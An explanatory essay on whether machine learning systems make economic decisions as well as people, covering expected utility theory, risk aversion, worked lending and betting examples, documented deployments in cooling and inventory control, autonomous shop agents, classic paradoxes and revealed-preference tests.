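# Can machine learning systems make economic decisions as well as people?

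## Economic decisions and expected utility

An economic decision, broadly defined, is a choice among options with uncertain outcomes, some of which are worth more to someone than others. Examples include buying shares, granting a loan, hiring a worker, insuring a cargo and deciding how much bread a café will need. Machine learning systems, which are programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, now make many such decisions or advise the people who make them. Whether they choose as well as people is a question for economics, computer science and, to some extent, philosophy.

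Whether machine learning systems make economic decisions as well as people depends on the task. A harder problem is defining "as well". The usual standard for a good decision is expected utility, which depends on how much the person or organisation affected values each possible result, and few have written those values down. Two people with the same choice and the same information can decide differently and both decide well, so a difference between a machine's decision and a person's does not by itself show that either decided badly.

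Economic decisions include more than financial ones. Money management, meaning investing, trading and allocating savings, is a narrow case that is convenient for comparisons because the results are in money and easy to add up. Deciding whether to see a doctor about a cough, which of two applicants to hire or how cold to keep an office building is also an economic decision, though much of what is at stake has no price. Even when everything has a price, the final sum of money is an incomplete measure of how good the decisions were.

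### Utilities and probabilities

Decision theorists break a choice into a few pieces. An option is something the decider can do. An outcome is a way things might turn out, including everything about it that the decider cares about. Each option has some probability, a number from 0 to 1, of leading to a given outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number for how much it is worth to this decider. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

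$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $A$ is the option, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the decider takes $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility. It rests on a few axioms about consistent preference. Philosophers dispute some of these axioms, but the theory remains the prevailing account of rational choice.

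The entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns a utility of 0 to being wet, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 10 to being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 2, 4 and 8 instead, the order of preference would be the same, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

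Expected utility depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities of outcomes as well as on their ranking, and the gaps are much harder to find out about a person. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice the theory recommends. Decision theorists now usually take utility to measure only a person's own preferences. On that reading, Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 have no common scale, so comparing the total utility each has earned can't show who decided better.

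### One applicant, two lenders

Suppose a lender gains 10 if a borrower repays a loan, which happens with probability $p$, and loses 60 otherwise. A risk-neutral lender, who cares only about average profit, expects to make $10p - 60(1-p)$. The lender grants the loan if this is positive, which is when $p$ is above 60/70, or about 0.857.

Another lender is more cautious. This one has wealth of 200 and a logarithmic utility function, an idea that goes back to the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954). Bernoulli supposed that a small gain is worth less the more one already has, in inverse proportion to one's wealth. Adding up many such small gains gives the logarithm. For the cautious lender, losing 60 takes away about 7.3 times as much utility as gaining 10 would add, where for the risk-neutral lender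 the ratio is simply six. Lending makes sense when

$$p\ln 210 + (1-p)\ln 140 > \ln 200,$$

which works out as $p > \ln(200/140)/\ln(210/140)$, or about 0.880.

Suppose an applicant has a 0.87 chance of repaying. The risk-neutral lender accepts, expecting an average profit of 0.9, while the cautious lender refuses. Both agree on the applicant's chance of repaying, and both have done the arithmetic correctly. If one were a machine and the other a person, their disagreement would be no evidence of which reasons better.

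They differ in risk aversion, the preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average payoff. We can measure it with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker values exactly as much as the gamble. Bernoulli gave a rule for computing this under logarithmic utility, which is to raise each possible final wealth to the power of its probability, multiply the results, and subtract the starting wealth. For this loan, the certainty equivalent is $210^{0.87} \times 140^{0.13} - 200$, or about −0.78. The loan makes money on average, but the cautious lender would rather pay 0.7 than grant it.

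Differences in wealth alone can change the decision, even between lenders of the same temperament. A richer lender with the same logarithmic function would accept the applicant if the lender's wealth were above about 342, and with wealth of 2,000 the threshold falls to about 0.859, almost the risk-neutral figure. Bernoulli made the same point with a Petersburg merchant who has goods worth 10,000 rubles at sea, on a route where five ships in a hundred sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, well above the average loss of 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy it if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and that an insurer with at least 14,243 rubles can sensibly offer it at that price.

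Not every choice depends on the lender's preferences. The two lenders disagree only about applicants between 0.857 and 0.880. A system that granted a loan at 0.70 or refused one at 0.95 would make the wrong decision for both lenders.

### Cooling a building

Machines had early success on tasks where someone had defined utility in advance. A well-known example is cooling data centres, the warehouses of computers behind online services. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built for this task. Its neural networks learned from the records of thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness, a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within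 operating limits.

Engineers switched the recommendations on and off at a live data centre, and cooling took 40% less energy with them on. Evans and Gao put the reduction in the site's overhead, the energy it uses beyond what the computers need, at 15%. At a hypothetical site that uses 12 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing, a 15% cut brings the 12 down to about 10 and lowers the total by less than 2%. The 40% figure is sometimes misreported as a cut in Google's whole energy bill. The evidence was also thin by the standards of a trial. It came from one site, with a graph of one typical day, and compared the recommendations with the site's ordinary operation rather than with a person who had the same readings and the same goal.

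*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a later version of DeepMind's system that set the controls itself every five minutes. Operators had previously carried out its recommendations by hand. The new version saved around 30% on average. The engineers confined it to a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety, and operators could switch it off at any time.

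Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more careful test at two commercial facilities, a university campus and a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. They alternated daily between a learned controller and the existing one for about three months at each site, and compared only hours with similar outside temperature and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The existing controller followed hand-written rules that engineers had tuned beforehand, and outperforming those fixed rules may not be the same as outperforming an engineer who can adjust the controls as conditions change.

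That project bears on the wider question mainly because people had to specify what the building's managers wanted, which was slow work even for a task as apparently well defined as cooling. Energy use was easy to specify, but the managers also cared about comfort and the safety of the equipment. They could tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they could not list in advance everything that might be. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on what the controller could do and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards. At times the limits contradicted one another and left no permissible action. The researchers also found it very hard to get the managers to say how bad a small violation would be compared with the energy saved.

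### Predictors, optimisers and agents

Machine learning systems differ in how much of a decision they make. Some are only predictors, such as a credit model that gives an applicant a 0.87 chance of repaying and leaves someone else to decide what to do with that probability. The estimate is the same whether the lender is cautious or risk-neutral.

Optimisers go further and pick the option that scores highest on an objective, the measurable quantity that someone has told or trained the system to maximise. The people or organisation the system acts for are its principal. Naudé (2023) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* that reward and loss functions in machine learning play the role of utility functions in economics (a loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed). However, these functions only stand in for the principal's utility, which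 may differ from the objective the system maximises.

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a stock control system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. By October 2025, the system was deciding how much to reorder of every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site, across more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, often in simulation, and shifts towards those that bring more reward. It replaced, among other things, a two-step system in which one program forecast demand and another calculated the best order from the forecast.

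The textbook objective for a problem like this assigns one cost to each unit of unmet demand and another to each unit left over. Alibaba found both costs hard to estimate, partly because it can't observe how many customers would have bought a product that was out of stock. The company instead uses the share of days on which a product runs out and the average number of days a unit sits in the warehouse. In one round of tests, it treated a one-percentage-point increase in stockouts as about as bad as two extra days of storage.

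That exchange rate does a lot of work. In those tests the version Alibaba preferred had a stockout rate 2.18 percentage points lower than one of its rivals, but it kept goods for 2.81 days longer. At two days to the point it wins comfortably. At anything under about 1.3 days to the point the rival wins, on identical data. (A retailer with such a rate would have trained both versions differently, but between these two the order would flip.)

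When Alibaba rolled the system out in April 2025, storage time fell by about one day for imported goods and two for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. That is an improvement regardless of how storage time is weighed against stockouts. An earlier pilot had shown larger reductions, of 9.53 days in storage time and 0.83 percentage points in stockouts, but Alibaba had picked products with inventory problems, and some of those would probably have recovered anyway. The April comparison was with a simulation of the company's older software, so it doesn't show how a human buyer would have done.

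Optimisers in commercial use tend to handle narrow tasks. Rawat (2026) reviews the documented cases in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* and finds that the learner is confined to one component of a larger system. At a Chinese hotel chain, for example, it set only the average discount, and a conventional program then divided the rooms among the different kinds of booking. Rawat does not count Google's data centres among the confirmed cases of reinforcement learning because there is no public technical source, though whether they qualify matters little for the present question.

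Language-model agents handle a much wider range of tasks. In these programs, a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out with tools over many steps. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, a budget of $21,000 and a café in Stockholm. Landymore reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) that Mona advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and ordered the stock, while people made the coffee. Its instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself, with no rule for trading profit against friendliness. Stan reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) that another agent, Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco,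 dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It is hard to say what number would settle whether the dismissal was a good decision.

Naudé argued in 2023 that all existing AI systems, including chatbots, operate in what the statistician Leonard Savage called small worlds, where it is always feasible to consider the options and their consequences before acting. That description still fits a cooling plant fairly well, but it fits a café poorly because nobody has listed the options beforehand.

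### Where deciders can differ

A companion entry on rivals to expected utility theory, also under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides the theory into three components: the utilities, the probabilities, and the rule that combines them into a choice. Before any of these can apply, someone has to think of the options. A machine and a person can therefore differ at any of four points, and when they disagree, it helps to know which one explains the disagreement.

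The options are the easiest part of a decision to overlook. The cautious lender turned down the applicant at 0.87 only because the choice was between the whole loan and none. If the lender could offer half the loan, with a gain of 5 or a loss of 30, the threshold would drop to about 0.868 and the lender should approve it, even though the applicant and the lender's attitude to risk are the same. A human loan officer who thought of the smaller loan would have done better than a program that could only accept or reject.

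Disagreements about probabilities are the easiest to resolve. If a loan officer estimates an applicant's probability of repayment at 0.84 and a model estimates it at 0.87, they will disagree about the loan even if both are risk-neutral. Repayment records can eventually test these estimates, since about 87% of a large group of applicants rated at 0.87 should repay. Loan outcomes can't test utilities in the same way. Even a thousand loans would not show whether the cautious lender's cutoff of 0.880 or the risk-neutral lender's cutoff of 0.857 is correct.

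Lenders can use different choice rules even when everything else about them matches. A third lender might refuse any loan that could lose more than a quarter of their wealth. With wealth of 200 and a possible loss of 60, this lender would turn away an applicant who is 99% likely to repay, whom both of the others would gladly accept. Someone who maximises expected utility with either of the other lenders' utility functions would call that a mistake, but the third lender may reply that they don't judge loans by a weighted average.

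## What theory allows us to call a better decision

Whether the third lender is making a mistake depends on why anyone should maximise expected utility. The usual justification is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It starts from a person's preferences between lotteries, which in decision theory are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. It then derives utilities from those preferences.

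### Four axioms and a theorem

Let $A \succsim B$ mean that someone likes $A$ at least as much as $B$, and let $pA+(1-p)C$ be a lottery that gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. The version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$ (or both, in which case the person is indifferent).
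- Transitivity: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- Continuity: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is some probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between $B$ and $pA+(1-p)C$.
- Independence: if $A \succsim B$, then $pA+(1-p)C \succsim pB+(1-p)C$ for any $C$ and any $p$.

Independence, the least obvious of these, means that a person choosing between two lotteries should ignore any part the lotteries share.

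Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function $u$ assigns each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u$. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form $au+b$, with $a$ positive, so only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary.

The proof also suggests a way to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their utility scale. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, and if we set them at 1 and 5,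 it has a utility of 4.

The theorem derives utilities from preferences, so it gives no reason to have one utility function rather than another. The cautious lender and the risk-neutral lender both satisfy all four axioms. So would someone who consistently preferred losing money to making it. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) criticizes expected utility theory for being unable to predict or explain why an agent has a particular utility function.

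This is also why two people's utilities have no common scale. Two travellers might both be indifferent at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, even if one loves Cardiff and can't bear Amsterdam while the other thinks all three are all right. They would make the same choices and so have the same utilities. To say that one of them gained more from a trip, we need a further assumption, such as that everyone's best outcome is worth the same. If we score a trading contest in dollars, we also assume that a dollar is worth the same to every contestant at every level of wealth. This is mostly not a problem when a machine and a person work for the same principal, because only the principal's utility function matters, though someone still has to find out what it is.

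The third lender, who refuses any loan that could lose more than a quarter of their wealth, breaks the continuity axiom. They prefer a certain wealth of 200 to any mixture of 210 and 140, however small the chance of 140. They would therefore give up 10 to remove a risk of one in a billion, and just as much to remove a risk of one in a trillion. Many people feel they would also refuse any gamble between winning $10 and dying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most of them would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

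### Rankings that need no utility function

Some options are better than others for almost everyone. The clearest case is a dominated option, one that is worse than another for everyone who prefers more to less. Suppose two applicants want the same loan on the same terms, and one has a 0.90 chance of repaying and the other 0.87. A lender with money for only one of them should choose the applicant at 0.90. This holds for the cautious lender and the risk-neutral one, and for a gambler who enjoys risk. In general, one option dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of yielding any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts. (The ranking covers only the money. If the applicant at 0.87 is the lender's niece, the lender may have another reason to choose her.)

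Second-order dominance ranks more options, but only for people who are risk-averse. Suppose a lender can either make one whole loan, gaining 10 or losing 60, or put up half the money for each of two such loans. Each borrower has a 0.9 chance of repaying, independently of the other. With two halves, the lender gains 10 with probability 0.81, loses 25 with probability 0.18, and loses 60 with probability 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the whole loan. Both plans make 3 on average, but every risk-averse lender should prefer the two halves. The general test compares how far each option falls short of a target on average, counting outcomes that meet the target as zero. If one option's average shortfall is no larger than the other's for every target, no risk-averse person should prefer the other. For a target of breaking even, the average shortfall is 6 for the whole loan and 5.1 for the two halves.

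We can also criticise a set of choices without knowing what the chooser values. Suppose a purchasing program has coffee machine A, would swap it for B, would swap B for C, and would then pay $50 to exchange C for A. A dealer could offer these trades in order and leave the program with its original machine and $50 less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and the philosopher Donald Davidson and colleagues gave an early version of the argument in 1955. The program has done badly by its own standard, since it agreed to each trade and would presumably prefer to have the $50.

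The cautious lender and the risk-neutral one both pass all of these tests. At a 0.87 chance of repayment, neither lending nor refusing dominates the other, and both lenders are consistent.

### Two credit models

Forecasts raise a similar problem. Suppose 400 people apply for loans. They come from four groups of 100 with different repayment rates, and two credit models assign them these probabilities:

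| Actual repayment rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 92% | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Both models are well calibrated, meaning that among people given the same forecast, the share who repay matches that forecast. Model A distinguishes the two weak groups and lumps the strong ones together, and Model B does the opposite. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. Lower scores are better. Model A's expected score is about 0.160 and Model B's is about 0.178, so A's forecasts are better on average.

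Model A has the better score but is much worse for our lenders. On the usual terms, a gain of 10 or a loss of 60, the risk-neutral lender accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above 0.857. With model A, this lender accepts both strong groups, making 440 on one and losing 400 on the other. With model B, the lender accepts only the group at 92% and makes 440. The cautious lender, whose threshold is 0.880, refuses everyone with model A and accepts the best group with model B. Most of A's advantage in the score comes from separating applicants at 20% from applicants at 60%, and neither lender would accept either group.

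A lender with good collateral might rank the models differently. If it gains 10 from a repayment and loses only 10 from a default, the threshold is 0.5. Model A then brings in 1,640 and Model B 1,440.

A model that told all four groups apart would be at least as good as A and B for every lender. The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general condition for this in the early 1950s. One source of information is at least as informative as another if someone could reproduce the second just by blurring the first. Anyone with the four-group forecasts could produce A's by averaging the top two, but nobody could produce B's forecasts from A's, or A's from B's. Blackwell proved that if this condition holds, every expected utility maximiser does at least as well with the first source, and if it doesn't, the second source is better for some decision.

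The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will always want to look at free, relevant evidence before deciding (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A machine that can read an applicant's whole file when a loan officer has time for two pages therefore has an advantage that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. But Good's proof assumes that the reader updates correctly on the evidence, and a badly trained model may not.

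### A bet with a rising average

Averages can mislead even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) discusses a repeated bet on a fair coin, in which a gambler's wealth grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. Each round multiplies the gambler's wealth by $(1.5+0.6)/2 = 1.05$ on average, so a risk-neutral gambler would always accept the bet.

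But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply the gambler's wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. Over a long run of tosses about half are heads, so typical wealth is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$ each round, a fall of about 5.1%. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their average wealth at the end should be about $13,150, nearly all of it held by a few enormous winners. The median player should have about 52 cents, and only about 14% of players should finish ahead.

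A gambler who can choose how much to stake has better possibilities. Staking a fraction $f$ of one's wealth each round multiplies it by $1+0.5f$ on heads and $1-0.4f$ on tails. The long-run growth rate is

$$g(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+0.5f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-0.4f),$$

which is highest at $f = 0.25$. Typical wealth then grows by about 0.6% a round. Above $f = 0.5$ it shrinks, even though the bet is still favourable on average. Choosing the stake that maximises growth is the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. After 100 rounds, the median player who follows it has about $186 and the average is about $346.

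Suppose a machine and a person bet on the same tosses, and in each round the machine stakes all its money while the person stakes a quarter of theirs. After 100 rounds, the person has more money about 96% of the time, but the machine's average wealth is about 38 times higher. Running more rounds won't settle which strategy is better, because that depends on what their principal wants. The machine's is better for the highest average wealth, and the person's is better for the best typical result.

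The Kelly rule is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would follow it anyway. The physicist Ole Peters and others have built an approach called ergodicity economics on this kind of correspondence. When wealth grows by multiplication, a person who maximises growth behaves like someone with logarithmic utility, and when wealth changes by fixed amounts, they behave like someone who is risk-neutral. On this view, we don't need to assume a psychological taste for caution. Economists have criticised the approach, and one response is titled *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023).

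The correspondence is mathematically sound, but I doubt it can replace the choice of a utility function, because maximising growth is itself one choice among many. For example, a gambler with $100 who needs $150 by tonight to avoid eviction should probably bet the full $100.

### Allais, Ellsberg and Rabin

Most objections to the standard start from choices that many people make, and would defend on reflection, but that no expected utility maximiser could make. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They also choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many take the certain $2,400 in one case and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the other. Choosing the certain sum implies that

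$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and choosing the 33% chance of $2,500 implies the reverse. No utility function can satisfy both, so these people violate independence.

A common reply is that the outcomes need a fuller description. Going home with nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is worse than going home with nothing after a long shot, because of the regret. If we count regret as part of the outcome, the two choices are consistent. However, any choice can be made consistent this way, so the theory no longer rules anything out. The philosopher Lara Buchak prefers to weaken the axiom. In her theory, people may reasonably differ in how much weight they give the worst outcomes, as well as in how much they value them. A machine that never made Allais's pair of choices would be more consistent than most people by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, but it might still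 decide poorly on behalf of someone who minds regret.

In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black has a probability below 1/3. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think the same about yellow. These beliefs can't both be true, because black and yellow together have a probability of 2/3.

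One rule that permits these choices is to consider every mixture the evidence allows and take the option with the best worst case. A bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning, but a bet on black may have none, because there may be no black balls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this rule as arguably much too cautious. Naudé instead draws on the economist Ken Binmore, who would apply expected utility only to agents that have already passed some other test of rationality. Naudé thinks AI developers do this implicitly, because the agents they select are not human. That inference seems hasty for programs trained on human writing, and experiments on real systems are a better guide.

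Rabin's objection concerns small bets. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they were. This looks like ordinary caution, but under Bernoulli's logarithmic function, only someone whose entire wealth is below $1,100 should refuse. For diminishing utility of wealth to explain the refusal at every level of wealth, an extra dollar must lose at least one eleventh of its value each time the person becomes $210 richer. These reductions compound, so even an infinite gain can be worth no more than $2,310 at the current value of a dollar, and a loss of $1,680 outweighs that. The same person should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning $1 billion.

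Hardly anyone would, so something must be wrong with the explanation. Cox and Sadiraj reply, as Schechter (2006) reports in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, that the problem arises only if utility depends on total wealth. If it depends on the income from a gamble, a refusal at one level of wealth has no such consequences at another. Giving up expected utility may not be enough to avoid the problem, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to rival theories.

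### Small worlds and simple rules

Leonard Savage extended the theorem in 1954 to decisions where nobody supplies the probabilities. From preferences that satisfy his axioms, one can work out both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities. But Savage thought the theory suited only small worlds. In a large world, some decisions have to wait until they arise, which Savage illustrated with the proverb about crossing a bridge when you come to it. Naudé concludes that building machines on expected utility confines them to small worlds.

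A less drastic conclusion is that the axioms apply to the options and events the decider has listed, but don't show whether that list is complete. Someone who suspects theirs is incomplete can set aside some probability for surprises, perhaps based on how often they have been surprised before. A café manager whose plans went wrong for unforeseen reasons in 3 of the past 20 months might assign a 15% chance to the same thing happening next month, though it is harder to estimate how bad it would be.

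The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues make the more practical criticism that, when data are scarce or the future may not resemble the past, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can do better than an attempt to find the optimum. For example, a lender offers the usual loan in two districts, where the true repayment rates are 89% and 85%, and has records of ten past loans in each. One policy is to estimate each district's rate from its ten loans and lend there only if the estimate is above 0.857, which takes at least nine repayments out of ten. This policy rejects the good district about 30% of the time and accepts the bad one about 54% of the time. Its average profit is 0.67 per applicant, compared with 0.90 from lending to everyone.

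A defender of expected utility would say that the estimating lender made an elementary error by treating a rate from ten loans as the true probability. If the lender had known that each district was equally likely to be an 89% or an 85% district, and had combined that correctly with the records, they would have lent in a district unless at least six of its ten borrowers had defaulted. They would therefore have lent to nearly everyone, so the simple rule is very close to the optimal policy here. I think both sides are right about this case. The proper calculation does at least as well as the simple rule, but it requires background knowledge that a real lender may not have and that the simple rule doesn't need.

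A person's rule of thumb may look crude and still be hard to beat. A machine learning system with a more sophisticated method can easily do worse if it has too little data.

### Would an advanced AI have to maximise expected utility?

Some writers on AI have used money pumps to argue that sufficiently advanced machines will maximise expected utility whatever their designers intend. They reason that agents that violate the axioms can be exploited, that developers and competition will tend to eliminate these agents, and that the remaining agents will satisfy the axioms. Naudé similarly expects evolutionary pressure to eventually remove exploitable agents from the population.

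One difficulty is that decision theorists have found money pumps for violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for violations of continuity. The third lender may be unwise to pay a fixed fee to avoid a tiny risk, but no series of trades would lead this lender to a guaranteed loss.

The pressure may also be weaker than the argument assumes. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, has the right goods to trade and wants to take advantage. It is usually easier to cheat someone by lying to them, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against that. Companies face competition, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclical preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three sites for a new shop as Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority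 prefers Z to X. Boards survive this, presumably because it seldom does them much harm. Full consistency also takes a lot of computation, and developers might do better to work on other things, such as teaching the system more about the stock market.

Finally, knowing that a machine maximises expected utility tells us very little unless we also know something about its utilities, because any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Suppose a machine pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It could still be maximising utility if it liked having a banana at noon, a carrot at one and an apple at two.

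A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. Competition should push machines towards consistency in situations they often meet, especially where inconsistency would cost them money. An inconsistency therefore counts more against a trading program that faces clever opponents all day than against a program that orders bread.

### Mistaken and improvable choices

A choice that fails by the chooser's own standard may still not be a mistake. *When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) defines a choice as improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of what the person wants and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. This includes all mistakes, but also some choices that are not mistakes. A shopkeeper who orders milk by rule of thumb may waste $3 a week, but the rule is sensible if a more exact order would take an hour to work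 out. A program that does the calculation in a second could still save the $3. I suspect much of what machines gain over people in routine decisions is of this kind, and it would be unfair to call it evidence of human irrationality.

It is hard to tell which choices could be improved. Researchers can hope to detect when people misunderstand their options, or understand them but fail to pick the best one. But Bernheim and colleagues doubt anyone could prove that a person has the wrong objective. If someone knows everything about the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, there are no further facts to show them.

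Researchers tested three ways of detecting improvable choices by studying people's caution over small bets. In the main experiment, 999 people made choices such as between a certain sum and a chance of winning $30, where the average payoffs differed by $1. The researchers balanced the tasks so that a risk-neutral person would choose the safe option half the time. When one option was certain, people chose it about three quarters of the time.

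One check was whether people understood the options. Those who described them correctly chose the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the caution. But in similar tasks with no risk, where one answer was worth more money, the check missed about a quarter of the wrong answers.

Another method was to ask people how confident they were. Confident people were more cautious, which would suggest that taking the risk was the error. But when the researchers asked a new group why they lacked confidence in their risky choices, in half of the cases the most important reason was that the option they had chosen might turn out badly. That is true of any gamble, so it doesn't mean they thought they had chosen wrongly.

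The remaining method was to look for the same pattern in the tasks without risk. People also chose the "safe" option there 64% of the time, although it was better in only half of these tasks. But many people had apparently mistaken them for gambles, so the result may not show that their caution is an error. Among those who understood that there was no risk, the pattern was much weaker, while their caution about real gambles remained.

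## Choice experiments on consistency and attitudes to risk

Most of the tests of consistency in the previous section need only a record of choices, so researchers can apply them to a language model much as they would to a person. The same record can also show how cautious the chooser is. Since 2023, economists have run several such experiments, mostly with tasks they or psychologists had already tried on people.

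### The budget test

In one common task, a subject repeatedly divides a budget between two goods whose prices change from round to round. Suppose the goods cost 1 and 2 per unit in one round, and the subject buys two units of the first and four of the second, written (2, 4). In another round the prices are 2 and 1, and the subject buys (4, 2).

The subject bought (2, 4) for 10 in one round, when (4, 2) cost 8, and bought (4, 2) for 10 in another, when (2, 4) cost 8. Someone who turns down a cheaper bundle must prefer the more expensive one, provided they had some use for the 2 they would have saved. So the subject prefers each bundle to the other, and no utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain both purchases.

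This subject breaks a rule that economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. The rule also forbids longer cycles, which Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, distinguish from contradictions between two choices. Suppose someone buys a drink three times, each time with $10 and paying all of it. They buy tea when coffee costs $9 and cocoa $12, coffee when cocoa costs $9 and tea $12, and cocoa when tea costs $9 and coffee $12. No two of these purchases conflict, but together they rank tea above coffee, coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea.

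The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains all of them. The theorem also gives a way to check. For each round $t$, with prices $p_t$ and chosen bundle $x_t$, we look for a utility $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra unit of money in that round, such that for every pair of rounds

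$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The last part, $p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t)$, is how much more the other round's bundle would have cost. In the example it is −2 for both rounds, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. When there are no cycles, a computer can find suitable numbers quickly, and usually many different utility functions fit the same purchases.

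A program can pass this test while making very poor choices. If it always spends its whole budget on the first good, it passes at any prices, because someone who cared only about that good would do the same. But the goods might be bets on a fair coin, with each unit of the first paying $1 on heads and each unit of the second paying $1 on tails. At prices of 2 and 1, the program then spends a budget of 10 on an even chance of $5 when it could have had an even chance of $10. The budget test does not detect that this choice is dominated.

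The experiment in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023) uses a stricter version that also compares each bundle with its mirror image. With a fair coin, (2, 4) and (4, 2) are the same gamble, so the subject in the first example made a mistake in each round by paying 10 for a gamble they could have bought for 8.

### How large a violation is

Subjects either pass or fail GARP, and one slip in fifty rounds is enough to fail. Researchers therefore usually report the critical cost efficiency index, which Afriat introduced in 1973. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) calls it arguably the most common measure of departures from rationality. To compute it, we count a rejected bundle as evidence of preference only if it cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the subject spent, and find the largest $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. In the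 first example, the rejected bundles cost 8 when the subject had spent 10, so the index is 0.8. This means, roughly, that the subject chose as if they had 20% less money.

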